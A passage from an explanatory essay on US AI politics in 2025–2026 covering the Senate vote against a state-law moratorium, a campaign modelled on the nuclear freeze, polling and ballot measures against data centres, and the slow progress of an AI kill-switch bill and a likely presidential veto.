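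The 99–1 Senate vote in 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws is a clearer success for organised pressure. The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. Public Citizen campaigned against the ban, so it has reason to celebrate the coalition's strength. But state officials had an interest in keeping their own powers, and they could call their senators directly. Andrews traces the final collapse to one senator, Marsha Blackburn, who backed out of a compromise. Public opinion may have made the vote easier, since few people were demanding less regulation, but it doesn't explain why the compromise failed that night.

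In early December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, the Associated Press reported. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, predicts that political resistance to regulation will "break dramatically" once it starts to give way.

The nuclear freeze movement is a mixed precedent. In 1982 its supporters held one of the largest demonstrations in American history in New York's Central Park and won eight of nine statewide referendums. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate did not, and no freeze became law. Historians disagree about how far the movement pushed President Reagan towards the arms treaty he signed in 1987. A mass movement with strong support in the polls may therefore wait years and get something other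 than what it asked for.

AI has not yet produced a movement of that size. The largest American protests of 2026 seem to have been about data centres, including a nationwide protest on 18 July pictured by MPR News. Business leaders have also started to apply pressure. According to Lau and colleagues, the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project wants the government to be able to stop companies from deploying models that could cause a catastrophe.

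### Why data centres were different

In February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). More people, 65%, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By November, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), a separate poll had put opposition to a local AI data centre at 72%. Opposition to data centres is still lower than support for an off switch.

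The smaller majority, which opposes data centres, has changed local law. Reason counted 41 local ballot measures related to data centres, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and opponents won all but two. (Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 that passed.) Organisers tend to propose such measures where opposition is already strong, so the results exaggerate national opposition.

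Residents can see and hear a data centre, and they may suspect it of raising their electricity bills. They also know who can stop it, because a council or zoning board has to approve the building. A ballot measure lets them decide for themselves, without having to get past a committee, a senator's objection or a presidential veto. They give up very little by blocking a data centre, since ChatGPT works just as well when its servers are in another state.

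A rogue AI system has none of these features. Most people have never been harmed by one, they can't vote on it locally, and stopping it might take away a tool they use at work. The local victories may not slow AI down if companies build elsewhere. Not every opponent of a data centre fears AI, either. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* called data centres "a convenient proxy" for wider worries, and mentioned income inequality and the low taxes that technology firms pay.

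Opposition to data centres has also reached Washington. Levy (2026) reported in August that it had led Trump to defend the industry (*Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*). On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill also changes federal permit rules, so some senators may have supported it for other reasons.

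### Weak demand, strong opponents or slow law?

The salience figures are consistent with broad but weak demand for AI safety, as is the lack of a party for voters to reward. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better or worse than Trump, AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%. But the law can change even when national demand is weak. Only 3% of voters called data centres the country's most important issue, yet opponents won because enough people in particular towns cared a great deal. Nobody has shown that the off switch has such committed supporters outside the campaign groups.

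Another possible explanation is that the public's wish is strong but industry and rivalry with China outweigh it. Trump's position supports this. According to the Associated Press, he sees AI as critical to global competition and the stock market, and he bristles at limits on it. But the industry does not always win. It lost the fight over state laws in 2025, and in late 2026 members of both parties were trying to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, so fear of China can also lead to tighter rules for a technology company. Rivalry is also part of public opinion, since most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll wanted to keep competing with China. The objection that stopped Kennedy's bill was about how much software it would cover.

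Congress can act quickly when its leaders agree, but legislators have not agreed on a remedy for rogue AI. In March 2024 the House voted 352–65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or see it banned in the United States, eight days after members introduced the bill, and a version became law the next month. Pew had found only 38% of Americans in favour of a TikTok ban a few months earlier, but legislators moved fast because they agreed on the danger and the remedy. The usual slowness of lawmaking may also explain why the AI Kill Switch Act had not passed by early December, when it was less than five months old. Most bills in Congress never pass, and the European Union took about three years to adopt its AI Act.

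Most of the delay so far is because the bills are new and legislators disagree about them, and it has done politicians little harm because the issue is a low priority for voters. The slow pace will be harder to excuse in 2027, when the Democrats, Lieu's party, control the House agenda. The main obstacle would then be a presidential veto. Giella reported that Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so even a united party would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
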